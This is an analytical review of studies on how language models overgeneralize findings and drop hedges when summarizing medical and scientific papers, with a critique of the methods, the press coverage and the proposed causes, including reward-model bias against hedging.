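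Peters and Chin-Yee report six models as significantly different from the abstracts, but only five met the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set to allow for running more than one analysis. The sixth, ChatGPT-4.5, had a p-value of 0.047.

They also report that no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarizing science. The counts support this for Claude 2, with generalized conclusions in 19 summaries and 20 abstracts, but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5's. The model broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed two. If it had been equally likely to do either, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

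The regression did not detect this because its estimate for Claude 3.7 is imprecise. The odds ratio is 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.95 to 5.5, which includes both no difference and a large one. Claude models overgeneralized less than most of the other models, but the newer ones still overgeneralized.

The claim that newer models are worse holds for LLaMA (51, then 89) and Claude (19, 31, 40), but only partly for OpenAI's models, which rose from 34 to 50 to 65 and then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Under the simple prompt, DeepSeek did slightly better than two of the older models.

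The published odds ratios overstate the gap between the older and newer models because the older models also summarized abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 had generalized conclusions. Subtracting the 20 medical ones leaves 88 of the 100 from the other journals, so there were few conclusions left for the models to broaden. The same subtraction gives 91 for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the non-medical abstracts, 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 86 for Claude 2's and 83 for LLaMA 2's. For these four models, almost all the measured overgeneralization was in medicine.

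Peters and Chin-Yee report odds ratios of 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and 9 for ChatGPT-4o. For the medical abstracts alone, the odds ratios calculated from the raw counts are 4 and 7.4. ChatGPT-4o still did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on these abstracts, but the gap was much smaller.

Peters and Chin-Yee offer two possible reasons why newer models do worse. Further training may overwrite skills a model already had, or the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which did better, was still a "research preview". This is weak evidence because it is only one model and the label doesn't show that it had less of this training.

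### The prompt that backfired

Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion to 1.9 times those under the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, although it seemed to make generalized conclusions less common in LLaMA 3.3's summaries and more common in DeepSeek's.

The effect of the accuracy prompt is smaller in percentages than "twice as likely" suggests. Among the six models with counts under both prompts, the share of medical abstract summaries that were generalized rose from 52.5% to 64%, a factor of about 1.2. More than half of that increase came from DeepSeek, whose count rose from 46 to 87. Without DeepSeek, the share rose from 54% to 60%.

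Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Its count fell from 31 to 24, a difference small enough to be chance.

Peters and Chin-Yee's explanation is "ironic rebound", a term from psychology. People who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, and a model told to avoid inaccuracies might likewise produce more of them. Peters and Chin-Yee present this as an untested guess and warn against treating models as if they were people.

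Length could also explain the result. One present-tense claim is enough to make a summary count as generalized, so a longer summary has more chances to include one. If the accuracy prompt led models to write more, the number of generalized summaries could rise even if each sentence was as careful as before. The regression adjusted for temperature, prompt and retesting, but not for length.

The coders also didn't check whether the accuracy prompt reduced other errors, such as wrong numbers or invented facts, and it may have. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters says people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, but "Our findings suggest the exact opposite." That is fair for the scope of conclusions but too strong for reliability in general, and it is based on a single wording of the request. Belem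 and colleagues had more success with an instruction to preserve certainty.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at this setting and found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. They therefore suggest a temperature of 0 for high-stakes work, though most chat websites don't let users change it.

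Belem and colleagues found the opposite for expressed certainty. At a temperature of 0, models changed the certainty of a sentence 9% to 20% more often than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the extra changes made the sentence more certain. The increase was largest for LLaMA 3.3. Both results can be true because the first concerns the scope of conclusions in whole summaries and the second concerns certainty in single sentences. But setting the temperature to 0 to keep a finding from being broadened may also remove some of its hedges.

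### Comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the AI summaries with human-written ones from *Journal Watch*. The *Journal Watch* summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of generalizing were 6.7 times as high for the AI summaries as for the articles, and 4.85 times as high as for the *Journal Watch* summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

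The figure of 4.85 averages over very different results. The 600 AI summaries consist of six sets of 100, and four of those sets came from GPT-4 Turbo, once through the programming interface and three times through the ChatGPT website. Converting the published coefficients gives these odds ratios against *Journal Watch*:

| Set of 100 summaries | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming interface | 2.1 |
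| GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT website, first run | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT website, second run | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT website, third run | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

DeepSeek did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on medical abstracts under the simple prompt but far worse on full articles, so a model's results on abstracts don't reliably predict how well it will summarize a whole paper. This matters for the advice to use Claude, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not test any Claude model on full articles.

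*Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison because its writers are experts in the field writing for other clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might generalize much more. They also didn't tell the models to write for experts. The comparison can still help a doctor decide whether a chatbot can replace *Journal Watch*. But it doesn't show that chatbots are worse than the people who write most science news, since the Cardiff studies found that they often exaggerate too.

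Belem and colleagues had models rewrite scientific findings as news, then used another model to check whether the certainty had changed. It detected a change in 44% to 75% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and in 24% of the news versions written by journalists. Belem and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other goals and may have known more about the research. Still, the result counts against the idea that models merely copy the habits of science journalism.

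### Is a change of tense an exaggeration?

Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee counted grammatical forms, which doesn't show that a summary exaggerated the evidence. Two of DeepSeek's summaries illustrate the problem. In one, DeepSeek changed the abstract's statement that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers to "is associated", but kept the details that the patients were adults with obesity and that the comparison was with nonsurgical care. The other summarized a study whose researchers had written that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Each change counts as one overgeneralization, although the first is much less likely to mislead a doctor.

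The published counts suggest that counting shifts in tense alone would have found nearly all the overgeneralizations. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee list how many summaries moved from past to present tense, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt this number equals the total number of overgeneralizations. The definitions probably explain this. A generic is always in the present tense, and so are most recommendations, so a summary that contains either will usually also contain a present-tense claim.

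This also helps explain why medical abstracts had so few generalized conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so their study partly measured whether models kept to those journals' house style.

Changing the tense is a particularly weak remedy because it doesn't restore missing details. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to summarize results in the past tense and use the coding scheme as a benchmark. A model that followed the instruction would score well on that benchmark. If LLaMA had written that dulaglutide "was an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes, the coders would have had no present-tense claim to record, but the summary would still have omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

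The measure is still useful. Coders can apply a rule about tense consistently, which is much harder to do when judging exaggeration, and in several published examples the change of tense came with a more serious loss. But the counts don't measure how often that happened, so 89 out of 100 can't be taken as the share of LLaMA's summaries that would mislead a reader.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the summaries they flagged often hedged their claims with words such as "suggests" or "may", but they reply that the original researchers might have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence. That seems right, because a hedge doesn't make a claim narrower. "Dulaglutide may help young people with diabetes" still covers far more people than the trial did. But readers can see from the hedge that the claim is uncertain, so the summary exaggerates less than the coding implies.

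Models can rank differently on certainty and scope, so the two need to be measured separately. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase, simplify and summarize 500 academic abstracts. LLaMA 3.3, which scored worst on scope in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, changed the certainty of 16% of claims, nearly the lowest rate of the five. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 23%, and it raised certainty 11 times as often as it lowered it, the largest imbalance of any model tested. Haiku is a small model that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test, and nobody has validated the study's automated judge against human readers for whole documents. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Claude's better score on scope as evidence that it preserves caveats in general.

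Grawitch also argues that an abstract is an odd standard for judging a summary. An abstract is itself a very cautious summary, whereas researchers use a paper's discussion section to explain what their results might mean. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so on this view a model should go beyond the abstract when it summarizes a paper.

Some evidence suggests that models treat a summary differently from a conclusion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedConclusion*, removed the conclusions from biomedical abstracts and asked models to write either a conclusion or a summary from what remained. Another model scored the results against the researchers' own conclusions on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-5.4 wrote a summary instead of a conclusion, its score for similar meaning barely changed, from 73 to 72, but its score for agreement on numbers fell from 88 to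 66. For Gemini 3 Flash, agreement on numbers fell from 86 to 58. Li and colleagues warn that the lower scores do not show that the summaries are unsupported. The models may have picked other correct details from the abstract.

But the results for full-length articles weaken Grawitch's argument. Those articles included the discussion sections in which researchers interpret their findings, and the AI summaries still generalized more often than the articles did. For ChatGPT-4o, the odds ratio was 24 when summaries were compared with full articles and 9 when they were compared with abstracts. A model given only an abstract also has no discussion section to draw on, so any interpretation it adds is its own.

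### How the study's own findings grew

Like the health research that the Cardiff group examined, Peters and Chin-Yee's paper was followed by a press release and then news stories. Utrecht University, where Peters works, opened its announcement by stating that "in up to 73 per cent of the cases" the models "produce inaccurate conclusions".

The figure of 73 comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, under the accuracy prompt. Generalized conclusions appeared in 93 of its summaries of medical abstracts and in 20 of the abstracts themselves, a difference of 73. "Up to" is technically correct because this was the largest difference in the study, and the lowest was minus 1, for Claude 2. The word "inaccurate" changes the finding more, because the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were true.

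The announcement is more careful further down, where it says that six of the ten models exaggerated and that the differences were often subtle. A Cardiff coder would still have recorded the stronger claim because it comes in the opening sentences.

Dolan (2025) changed the same number again in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Dolan wrote that summaries from newer models were "up to 73% more likely to include overgeneralizations", which mistakes a difference of 73 percentage points for a relative increase. Going from 20% to 93% is an increase of 365%, so the mistake greatly understates LLaMA's overgeneralization rather than exaggerating it. Dolan also kept several caveats that other outlets left out, including the focus on medicine and the expert readership of *Journal Watch*.

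The claim about "five times" changed in stages:

| Text | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's abstract | AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations | Treats an odds ratio of 4.85 as a likelihood |
| News release on Scimex | Analysis of 4,900 summaries found "some chatbots were nearly five times more likely" to overgeneralize | Attaches the figure to all 4,900 summaries instead of 600 |
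| Scimex's own introduction | The 4,900 were summaries "of scientific abstracts", and chatbots were "five times more likely" to overgeneralize than experts | Drops "some" and "nearly", and turns the articles into abstracts |
| Live Science | "ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely" to oversimplify than experts | Adds Llama, which was not in this comparison |

Scimex's introduction describes a comparison that did not take place, because no expert summarized the abstracts for this study. Live Science also wrote that Claude "performed well on all testing criteria", although Claude was not part of the comparison with experts.

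The first change in the table is in the paper itself. Times Higher Education followed the paper's wording when it reported that generalization was 39 times as likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries. The true ratio was about four and a half, but a coder who compared the article with the paper would find no exaggeration. The second change came in the news release, before any journalist was involved, which fits what the Cardiff group and Yavchitz and colleagues found about where overstatement begins.

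In these examples, people writing about lost caveats left some out themselves, even though they presumably had the problem in mind. The examples don't show how common such errors were in the coverage as a whole.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. No one appears to have published a rerun of their study on models released in 2026, so it is unknown how often current models would produce generalized conclusions under the same coding.

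Grawitch reports the closest thing to a rerun in a footnote. He gave Peters and Chin-Yee's article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the three prompts, and the same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear". He calls the test small and anecdotal. Because it used only one article, we can't tell whether the models have improved or the article was an easy case.

Belem and colleagues asked more recent models to rewrite findings as news. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the findings, Claude Opus 4.7 of 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash of 70%. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly raised it. Larger Claude models did better than smaller ones at this task, but larger GPT models did not. *Narrative License*, a page by a University of Pennsylvania research group, also reports that AI summaries often made research sound more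 certain. It adds that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's beliefs, which Peters and Chin-Yee could not test because they used fixed prompts.

AI models may be starting to narrow findings rather than broaden them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra added limits and dropped claims when it rewrote paragraphs.

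## Tests that follow single hedges and spun results through AI rewriting

Peters and Chin-Yee coded the conclusion of each summary as a whole, so their counts can't show what happened to individual hedges such as "possible" or "may". Du and colleagues tracked such hedges as language models rewrote hospital records, and Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tracked spin in reports of cancer trials. In both studies, models could often identify the hedge or spin when asked about it, but dropped the hedge or repeated the spin when writing.

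### A benchmark of diagnostic hedges

Du and colleagues took 1,200 documents from two research collections of patient records, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They found 9,184 pairs, each made up of a cue, such as "possible", and the diagnosis or finding it modifies, such as "pneumonia". They sorted the pairs into five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Examples of cues | Pairs |
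|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| 2 | Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| 3 | Possibly present | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| 4 | Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| 5 | Only something to check | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

Level 1 contains plain negations, which are not hedges, and it makes up 35% of the pairs.

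The researchers extracted the pairs with pattern-matching rules and a medical dictionary. They avoided language models for this step because the same kind of system would then have produced both the answer key and the answers. Two of them, who had medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct.

Three models then wrote a brief handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The plain prompt only described the task. The guarded prompt also told the model to use only information in the source, to keep the source's level of detail, and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements".

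Du and colleagues measured retention, which is the share of pairs whose diagnosis appears anywhere in the output. For the retained pairs, they reported how often the model did each of the following:

- kept the same level of certainty (preservation)
- dropped the cue and stated the diagnosis as fact
- moved part of the way towards certainty
- moved away from certainty (over-hedging)

The arrows in the table run from the plain prompt to the guarded one. The last column is retention multiplied by preservation, or the share of all pairs that reached the reader intact.

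| Model and task | Retained | Level preserved, of those retained | Stated as fact, of those retained | Intact, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% | 24% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% | 23% → 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% | 24% → 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% | 11% → 16% |
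| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% | 18% → 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 18% → 24% |

Under the plain prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty in 34% to 46% of retained pairs and stated the claim as fact in about two in five. They over-hedged in only 1% to 2%, so nearly all the measured changes were towards greater certainty.

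Gemini's summaries kept half the diagnoses and gave 46% of those with the right level of certainty, so about 23% of all the diagnoses appeared with the right certainty. Not all of the other 77% are mistakes, because a handoff summary has to leave things out, and the next doctor may not need to read that there was no rib fracture.

The share of all pairs that a model turned into definite statements is more worrying. For Gemini's summaries, it fell from 19% under the plain prompt to 15% under the guarded one. This improvement is smaller than the fall from 38% to 24% suggests, because the guarded prompt also made Gemini keep more diagnoses, some of which it stated as fact. For Claude's patient versions, the share was about 15% with either prompt.

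### How far to trust "two in five"

Du and colleagues explain how they searched the outputs for each diagnosis, but not how they graded the certainty of the surrounding words. If they reused their list of cues, they would have counted some careful paraphrases as lost hedges. The full list includes "may be" and "might be" but not "may have" or "might have", so a search for the listed cues would find no hedge in "You may have pneumonia", a natural sentence to write to a patient. This problem would be worst in the patient versions, where the models changed the most wording and the measured losses were largest.

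Negations could distort the results in either direction, because the list includes "no" and "negative for" but not "not". If a model changed "no evidence of pneumonia" to "the scan did not show pneumonia", it would have kept the meaning, but strict matching could record the new wording as a definite diagnosis of pneumonia.

On the other hand, negations are easy to preserve, so counting them may make the loss of hedges look smaller than it is. Suppose the grading worked well, Gemini's summaries kept 90% of the negations, and negations were as common among the retained pairs as in the whole benchmark. The overall figure of 46% would then mean that the summaries kept only about 21% of the real hedges. Du and colleagues don't break these results down by level, so we can't tell which distortion is larger.

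The reported outcomes don't add up to 100% either. Under the plain prompt they cover 84% to 92% of the retained pairs, and the paper does not explain what happened to the rest.

Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain. This is a useful check because it doesn't rely on matching words. They then compared the model's judgments with those of 129 people. The people agreed only weakly with one another, but the model's judgments were closer to their average than a typical individual's were.

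Belem and colleagues applied this method to 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which five models paraphrased or simplified. The models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 38% of the sentences, depending on the model and the task. Half of the original sentences were fairly certain. The models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences, counting slight changes as well as outright loss of a hedge.

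The two studies used different documents and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the true rate at which hedged diagnoses become definite is probably below two in five, though it isn't small. Larger models did not clearly do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29% of the sentences it paraphrased, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27%.

Belem and colleagues also found lower rates, 2% to 5% of sentences, when models rewrote the whole findings section of a report. Most sentences in such a section are plain descriptions like "the right lung is clear", so this figure is a poor measure of what happens to the hedged ones.

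A summary can become the source for the next summary, so a hedge may be rewritten more than once. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence, it raised the certainty in 20% of cases. After it paraphrased its own output four more times, the figure was 40%. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", in steps that each look small.

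For scientific findings, by contrast, most of the change came in the first rewrite, and later ones added little. Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology sentences can lose more hedges because they contain about three times as many hedge words per hundred words as the scientific findings do, but they did not test this explanation.

### Why a similarity score misses the loss

Developers often check a summary by measuring how similar it is to its source. BERTScore, a common measure, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Because the score is an average, deleting "possible" from a 200-word summary barely changes it, even though the deletion may change what a doctor does.

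Du and colleagues calculated BERTScores for all their outputs and got between 82% and 86%. Gemini's summaries under the plain prompt and gpt-oss-120b's under the guarded prompt scored almost the same, 84.65% and 84.64%, although Gemini preserved the level of certainty in 46% of retained pairs and gpt-oss-120b in 56%.

Belem and colleagues got the same result with another similarity measure, which stayed high through five rounds of rewriting while the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain.

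A better test is to check for hedges directly. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) covers whether a summary overstates a conclusion by omitting words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact.

### Telling the model to keep the hedges

The guarded prompt raised preservation for every model and task, by 7 to 19 percentage points. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a general request for accuracy made broad conclusions more common. The studies measured different things, but a specific instruction about hedges may work better than a general one about accuracy.

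Belem and colleagues have some evidence for this, because they added their instructions one at a time. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced the number of changes in certainty, but increases still outnumbered decreases by as much as before. Increases and decreases became about equally common only after they added an instruction to preserve certainty.

That removed the bias on average, but individual sentences were still unreliable. With all three instructions, models changed the certainty of 40% of paraphrases and 42% of news rewrites, down from 51% and 64%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but they can still mislead someone who reads only one summary.

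Du and colleagues' guarded prompt contained so many instructions that it's hard to know which helped. The request to keep the source's level of detail may have led models to copy more of the original wording, including the hedges. The slightly higher BERTScores under the guarded prompt fit this explanation.

Keeping hedges can also make a text harder to read. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three models write 4,500 patient summaries from simulated menstrual-health records. Instructions to stay close to the evidence and preserve uncertainty consistently reduced the share of uncertain observations that the models stated as definite, but they also made the summaries more technical and raised the reading level. A claim counted as definite if it contained no hedge word, so a model could improve its score by writing "may" more often.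 An expert would need to judge whether the extra hedges were in the right places, and Ayadi and colleagues had not yet compared their measures with expert judgment.

### Spin in cancer abstracts

Yun and colleagues studied how models handle sources that overstate their results. They used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no statistically significant difference on any primary outcome. Boutron and colleagues had written a neutral version of each abstract, nearly the same length, for an earlier trial with clinicians. In one pair, the original concluded that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective as" its comparator, while the neutral version said it was "not more effective".

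The researchers first asked 22 models whether each abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, while some others gave the same answer for every abstract.

Next, the models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun abstracts than for the neutral ones. Clinicians and cancer researchers had answered the same question with a gap of 0.71, and all 22 models had a larger gap than that.

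The size of the gap doesn't show whether a model rated the spun version too high, the neutral version too low, or both. The neutral rating could be too low because the breast cancer trial compared two active drugs, fulvestrant and anastrozole, and a drug that works no better than an effective alternative can still benefit patients.

The models also wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, suitable for a fifth-grader. Three models then rated the treatments again from these summaries alone, with gaps of 2.5, 3.6 and 4.3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was almost the same for the summaries (2.47) as for the abstracts (2.50), which suggests that simplifying the text neither removed the spin nor added to it. No human readers rated the summaries, so it's unclear how much the spin would affect a patient.

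A summary can carry over spin from an abstract without stating anything false. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, summarized spun and neutral versions of an abstract about a treatment for brain tumours. Both summaries included the finding that patients did not live longer or stay independent for longer. The summary of the spun version ended with the statement that the treatment "did help lower the risk of the tumors returning", while the other ended with the statement that it was no better than observation for most outcomes. A check of each summary against its abstract would pass both, because the spin is in the abstract's emphasis.

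Yun and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the effect on the ratings. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier answer to that question, or asked it to detect spin and rate the treatment in the same prompt. They also repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

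| Prompt | Gap in benefit rating, 30 cancer pairs | Gap, 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| With the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Detect spin, then rate | 1.14 | Some reduction |

The result for the correct label is less impressive than it looks. The prompt also told models to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, so they could tell from the label which version to rate lower.

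Asking a model to detect spin and give its rating together is more practical because it requires no label. But part of the effect may come from making models rate every abstract lower. In one pair, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one. AlpaCare 7B, a small medical model, overcorrected and rated the spun abstracts 1.29 points lower than the neutral ones.

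The gaps may be smaller in the larger sample because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human experts had. Yun and colleagues did not test whether any of these prompts keeps spin out of a summary, which is what a patient would read.

### Recognizing a hedge and preserving it

Du and colleagues also directly tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognize the levels of certainty. They gave it definitions of the levels and 500 short snippets, 100 from each level. It named the right level 78% of the time, doing best on clear negations and worst on "possible". When it had to rank five diagnoses by certainty, it got the whole order right 48% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

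When the same model wrote summaries, it had preserved the level in only 46% of retained pairs. Du and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is less in understanding hedges than in prioritizing them over brevity and fluency.

The two percentages come from quite different tests. One used short snippets, with each level equally common, and gave the model the definitions. Its answer key was also imperfect. "Possible" and "could be" appear in the lists for both level 3 and level 5, so even an ideal reader would have lost marks. But the guarded prompt supports the same conclusion. It raised preservation in Gemini's summaries from 46% to 63% without giving definitions or explaining what a hedge is, so the model must already have been able to preserve many of those hedges.

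Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the clearest case in Yun and colleagues' study, recognized spin almost perfectly but still rated treatments 2.5 points higher when the abstract contained it. A model's ability to explain spin, or to find it on request, is therefore poor evidence that its summaries will be free of it.

The gap suggests that making the comparison a separate step could help. After writing a summary, a model could check what happened to each hedge in the source. Du and colleagues and Belem and colleagues both recommend some form of checking against the source, but neither group tested it.

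### Possible causes

Nobody has isolated what makes models drop hedges. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: models learn from text that already overstates its claims, training rewards confident answers, and hedges disappear when models shorten a text.

The training text plausibly overstates findings, since press releases and news stories often exaggerate. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found that their claims also mostly use confident language and seldom express uncertainty. Some of the rewrites that Belem and colleagues collected sound like newspaper writing. When asked for a news version of a finding that began "These studies provide evidence that", Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered that".

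But GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that" in the same test, although it presumably learned from much of the same public text. Models also changed the certainty of findings more often than journalists did. Models may learn confident phrases from their training text, but that may not explain why some use them so much more than others.

The evidence about rewards is more direct. Companies commonly have people compare answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that models trained this way used more confident wording than hedges, while models without this training did the opposite. The human raters marked down hedges rather than favouring confident wording as such.

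Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" added. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored wrong answers higher when the hedge was absent.

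People may rate hedged statements lower even when they find the hedges useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that 210 participants rated hedged messages about a puzzle as less correct, although the hedges helped them tell right moves from wrong ones.

All of this evidence concerns hedges about a system's own answers or messages. A summary has to pass on someone else's hedge, and a model could treat the two differently. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because it examined summaries at successive stages of training. It used 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models tend to treat as true in one and conflicted with it in the other. Before training on preferred and rejected answers, the model Tulu-3 70B summarized the agreeing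 documents faithfully 4 percentage points more often than the conflicting ones. After that training, the gap was 31 points. On safety-related topics, the model reported the opposite of the conflicting document's claim in 47% of cases, up from 6%.

So preference training can make summaries less faithful. But the test could reveal little about lost hedges, because its documents presented each claim as the conclusion of a large study. In many of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues recorded, models instead weakened a claim or refused to summarize it. Disagreement with the source doesn't seem to explain lost hedges, since Belem and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's agreement with a finding and the change in certainty when it rewrote that finding.

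Pressure to be short explains part of the loss. In Belem and colleagues' data, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. Yet when they looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised the certainty about half the time. Du and colleagues' results also count against length as the main cause. The handoff summaries had to be concise and the patient versions did not, but the summaries preserved more of the hedges in every comparison. (The grading problem with paraphrases could account for some of that difference.)

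*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a length limit made some summaries more faithful. The share of unfaithful content fell from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but rose from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais-70B. These figures are not counts of lost hedges. A shorter summary has less room for invented facts, so a length limit could easily reduce inventions while also removing hedges.

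Length and rewards may not be separate causes. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalize long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for long ones. A hedge makes an answer longer and less confident, so a reward model could lower its score for both reasons.

Of the three explanations, the bias against hedges in training has the best support, but nobody has yet done the decisive experiment, which is to give one model the same hedged abstracts before and after preference training and count the hedges that survive. Zahraei and colleagues have already run summaries through the successive versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, which are openly available, so the experiment would not be hard to do.

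## When models revise and draft research: caution removed and caution added

The studies of summaries compare the qualifiers in a summary with those in its source text. But researchers now use language models to write the source text too, so a paper can lose or gain caution before anyone summarizes it. Even a faithful summary would then convey more or less certainty than the researchers intended.

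### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared 16,754 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with 28,192 later ones. They counted uses of ten hedges, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely". In the abstracts, the frequency of these hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. The earlier papers came from only two of the four conferences in the collection, but hedges also fell within each of those two, by 31% and 21%.

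The average abstract was 177 words long, so hedges dropped from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Most of these abstracts had no hedges to begin with.

Jang and colleagues think the pattern fits language models removing cautious wording, because a change in the field's norms should also have made assertive words more common. That isn't a strong argument, because researchers can start using "might" less without using "prove" more.

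The 22.8% drop in hedging is also large relative to estimated model use. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024, roughly the middle of their later period. If those abstracts started with an average number of hedges, the models would have had to delete every one to produce a drop that large. Either machine-learning researchers used the models much more than other computer scientists did, or something else also reduced the hedging.

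*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) comes closer to linking the change to the models. It found that hedging in engineering abstracts fell from about 2024, mainly in those that language models had probably influenced. Hedging also fell slightly in the others, perhaps because the classification missed some that models had helped write. Researchers who use language models may also differ from those who don't, so even this comparison can't isolate the models' effect.

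### Why the timing is not proof

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison. They calculated monthly averages for 638,937 abstracts from the preprint servers arXiv and medRxiv and fitted a trend line to the months before November 2022. They then checked whether the trend changed at that point and how far the 2023 and 2024 averages were from a continuation of the old trend.

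The table gives their results for hedging, in standard deviations of the monthly averages before ChatGPT. This unit reflects how much hedging normally varied from month to month.

| Preprints | Abstracts | Change in yearly trend | 2023–24 average compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | 403,247 | −1.31 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| arXiv, statistics | 115,255 | −0.98 | −0.89 |
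| arXiv, quantitative biology | 38,424 | −0.56 | −0.94 |
| medRxiv, medicine | 82,011 | +0.81 | +0.91 |

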